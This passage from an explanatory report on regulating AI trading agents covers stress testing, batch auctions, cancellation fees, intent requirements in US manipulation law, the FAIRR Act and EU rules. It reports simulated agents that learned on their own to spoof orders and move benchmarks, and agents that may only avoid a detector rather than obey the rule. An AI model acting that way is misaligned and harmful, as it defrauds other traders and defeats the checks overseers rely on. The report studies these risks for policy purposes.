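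Hall also suggested training agents to respect the regulators' rule book. The AI company Anthropic had trained a language model to criticise and revise its own answers according to written principles, and he was cautiously optimistic that a similar method might work for trading. An agent that outputs only order sizes cannot read rules, so its developer would have to turn each rule into a reward or a constraint. Byrd's detector is an attempt to do this for one rule.

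Hall wanted a further test of whether an agent values compliance itself or only avoids getting caught. Training with a detector cannot teach this difference, because if the reward falls only when the detector reacts, the agent gets the same reward for obeying the rule as for breaking it unnoticed.

Current rules require a good deal of testing, but much of it does not check whether an agent would exploit market weaknesses or stress. The RTS 6 stress test checks whether a firm's systems can handle twice their highest volume of the previous six months. Firms must also test whether an algorithm might contribute to disorderly trading. The FCA found that some firms tested this with theoretical scenarios, some with historical periods of stress, and others with both. Replaying a historical crisis can show that an agent sells at a bad moment, but not whether its sales would make prices fall further.

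The FCA also found that some firms considered the risk of misconduct more thoroughly after trading than during testing, so a manipulative strategy there could reach the market before anyone had checked for manipulation. Some compliance departments knew too little about the algorithms to challenge them effectively. The FCA later required two firms to give formal assurances of improvement, called attestations, according to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025).

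Test results can also become invalid if an agent keeps learning. ESMA includes retraining a machine-learning component in its list of changes after which firms should consider retesting, and warns that many small adjustments can add up to a material change. The simplest way to comply would be to stop the agent from learning between tests, but the agent would then adapt more slowly to market changes.

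Even careful tests can miss rare behaviour. If an agent reacts harmfully on one simulated day in a thousand, a 500-day test has a 61% chance of missing it. The choice of opponents matters too, since Tran and Yu found that the same language model learned quite different pricing strategies depending on which opponents it faced. Testing against unfamiliar traders would help, but no simulation can include every program the agent will meet.

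### Changing the rules of the market

Exchanges can remove some weaknesses for every trader, whether or not a firm controls its agents well. One proposal is to replace continuous trading with frequent batch auctions, which collect orders for a short period and then execute all trades at one price. Within a batch, nobody can buy just before a customer and sell just after, so a sandwich attack earns nothing.

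Batch auctions would not prevent benchmark manipulation or a pump and dump, because large real purchases can still raise the price of a batch. Spoofing would also remain possible if the exchange displays waiting orders, since a trader could place misleading orders and cancel them before the auction. Hiding the orders would remove the false signal, but also the genuine information that made prices more accurate in Wang and colleagues' simulations without a spoofer. No published experiment seems to have trained the same profit-seeking agent in continuous and batch markets and compared what it learns.

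A fee for cancelled orders might also deter spoofing, but it is hard to design one that falls mainly on spoofers. In the Apple example based on the model by Cartea and colleagues, the spoofing agent and the honest seller each place two orders in two seconds and cancel about 1.8 of them on average, so a flat fee per cancelled order would cost them the same. A fee per share would fall more heavily on the large misleading order, but also on any market maker that offers hundreds of shares. Byrd's unrestricted agent learned to spoof even though it paid a small charge for every order and cancellation.

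Trading halts have better support as a defence against crashes because they helped in Wang and Saxena's simulation. However, they would not detect manipulation on a calm day.

Exchanges can also ask market makers to commit to quoting for part of the day, and can reward those who stay during stress. British rules on such agreements are in UK RTS 8. A&O Shearman's *UK FCA consults on equity market transparency and considers market structure developments* reports that the FCA proposed to revoke UK RTS 8 entirely in summer 2026. An obligation to quote might keep some market makers in a difficult market, but they may not sign up if it exposes them to large losses.

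### When nobody intended the manipulation

In the United States, a market manipulation claim generally requires proof of intent and of a manipulative act. In *How Artificial Intelligence Will Shape Securities Regulation*, Rauterberg (2025) argues that both may be hard to prove when an agent has learned its own strategy. He draws on his research with Shearer, Wellman and Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve governor who has also warned about self-learning algorithms.

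One agent learned to move a benchmark because its reward included a contract tied to that benchmark. If a firm deployed such an agent, its staff could truthfully say they had asked only for profit and never meant to distort a price. The program itself has no intent in the legal sense.

The manipulative act is also hard to prove, for a related reason. The agent's purchases were real trades at prices the sellers accepted, with no false statement or fake order. American regulators have treated such trades as manipulative when the trader's purpose was to move the price. If a real trade is manipulative only because of its purpose, a case that cannot show intent cannot show a manipulative act either.

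Spoofing law has the same gap, because the American statute defines spoofing by the intent to cancel an order before it trades. Byrd notes that under guidance from the CFTC, the futures regulator, reckless trading is not spoofing, so an agent that learned to spoof by accident might not break this rule.

Rauterberg calls the problem "serious and imminent". The simulations support the first word better than the second, since no regulator or court has publicly identified a learned manipulator. The gap is also narrower than it first appears, because what the firm's staff knew still matters:

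- If a developer chose the reward in the hope that the agent would manipulate prices, the developer had intent. Messages or testimony could prove it, as the programmer's testimony helped to do in Coscia's case. An appeals court unanimously upheld that conviction in 2017, as the CLS Blue Sky Blog records.
- If a manager recognised the pattern and left the agent running, a prosecutor could argue that the manager had adopted the strategy.
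- If nobody at the firm looked, intent is much harder to prove, although the firm may have been careless.
- If the firm tested thoroughly and still missed the strategy, there may be no intent or carelessness to punish, even though other traders lost money.

A law based only on intent therefore gives a firm some reason not to look too closely at a profitable agent.

### Reasonable care or harm in place of intent

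The Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction (FAIRR) Act, a bill that Senator Mark Warner introduced in December 2023, would have made anyone who deployed an AI system liable for its violations of securities law, without proof of intent, unless they had taken reasonable steps to prevent them. The benchmark research partly inspired the bill. Rauterberg describes its standard as essentially negligence. A firm that never checked its system for violations would have been liable, but a firm that tested carefully would not, even if a violation still occurred.

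He expects AI to push the law towards rules that shape the whole market in advance, with lighter penalties and less attention to any one trader's state of mind. Exchanges and brokers already stand between traders and the market, so regulators could act through them. Penalties would be lighter because a long prison sentence is hard to justify for someone who only failed to test a program well enough.

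The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025, and no federal law appears to have removed the intent requirement for AI trading since then. In April 2026, Ropes & Gray's *Enforcement attorneys analyze AI's impact on financial markets and trading regulation* (2026) still described proving intent as a key difficulty under Section 10(b), the main American provision on securities fraud, and under the wire fraud statute. The wire fraud acquittals in the cryptocurrency cases suggest that wire fraud charges are also unreliable when a program trades without making a false statement.

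European law is better suited to trading agents because the Market Abuse Regulation defines manipulation largely by its effect on the market and explicitly mentions algorithmic trading. A regulator can impose an administrative penalty without proving intent, although criminal penalties generally require it. Purpose can still matter, because a trader may defend some price-moving trades by showing that they had a legitimate reason and followed an accepted market practice. A firm that cannot explain its agent's trades might find this defence harder to use.

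*AI Trading and the Limits of the EU Enforcement Regime* proposes going further, with a definition of manipulation based on harm, new liability rules and "bounty hunters" who would look for manipulation. A harm test would avoid arguments about intent, but a test based on harm alone could punish any investor who had to sell a lot in a thin market. The selling program of 2010, for example, did far more damage than most spoofing, although its user deceived nobody and lost money from the fall in prices. The test would therefore need some way to separate necessary trading from trading that profits by distorting the price.

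### Whether existing duties are enough

A regulator may not need to prove manipulation if it can show that a firm failed to control its algorithm. In the United States, the SEC's Market Access Rule requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to maintain risk controls and supervise them. The SEC brought its first case under this rule against the broker Knight Capital, whose faulty software had sent millions of unintended orders, and did not have to show that anyone meant to disrupt the market. Knight Capital paid $12 million to settle the case in 2013.

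According to ESMA, a firm in the EU remains responsible for an algorithm even if another company supplied it. Compliance staff must understand in general how the firm's algorithms work, and the firm should be able to explain how AI affects the algorithms' decisions. The EU's AI Act adds little to these requirements because it does not currently class algorithmic trading as high-risk.

Britain also holds individuals responsible. The Bank of England cited its regime for senior managers and the rules on market conduct as protections against manipulation that emerges without a manager's knowledge. Under the regime, a senior manager can be liable for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach. The FAIRR Act would have introduced a similar liability for AI. Hall was unsure whether regulators needed to require training on the rule book, since they already hold managers responsible for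 what their algorithms do.

The Regulatory Review's *AI and the Future of Market Manipulation* describes a proposal by the legal scholar Tom Lin that also builds on existing tools. He would reduce a firm's culpability if it has a strong compliance programme, and include AI in regulators' stress tests. This would give firms a reason to check for harmful strategies instead of remaining ignorant of them.

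For firms within these rules, the view that existing duties are enough is fairly persuasive as a matter of law, especially in Europe. Whether those duties are enough in practice depends on what regulators accept as adequate testing. Byrd recommends that regulators encourage or require firms to use several detectors as a good-faith effort to prevent accidental misconduct, which would be a sensible minimum. But a firm could then point to a low detector score while other traders kept losing money, as the order-book traders did in his experiment. Regulators could also ask firms to report, from the same simulation, how much other traders lose when the agent is present, compared with when an honest agent does the same job.
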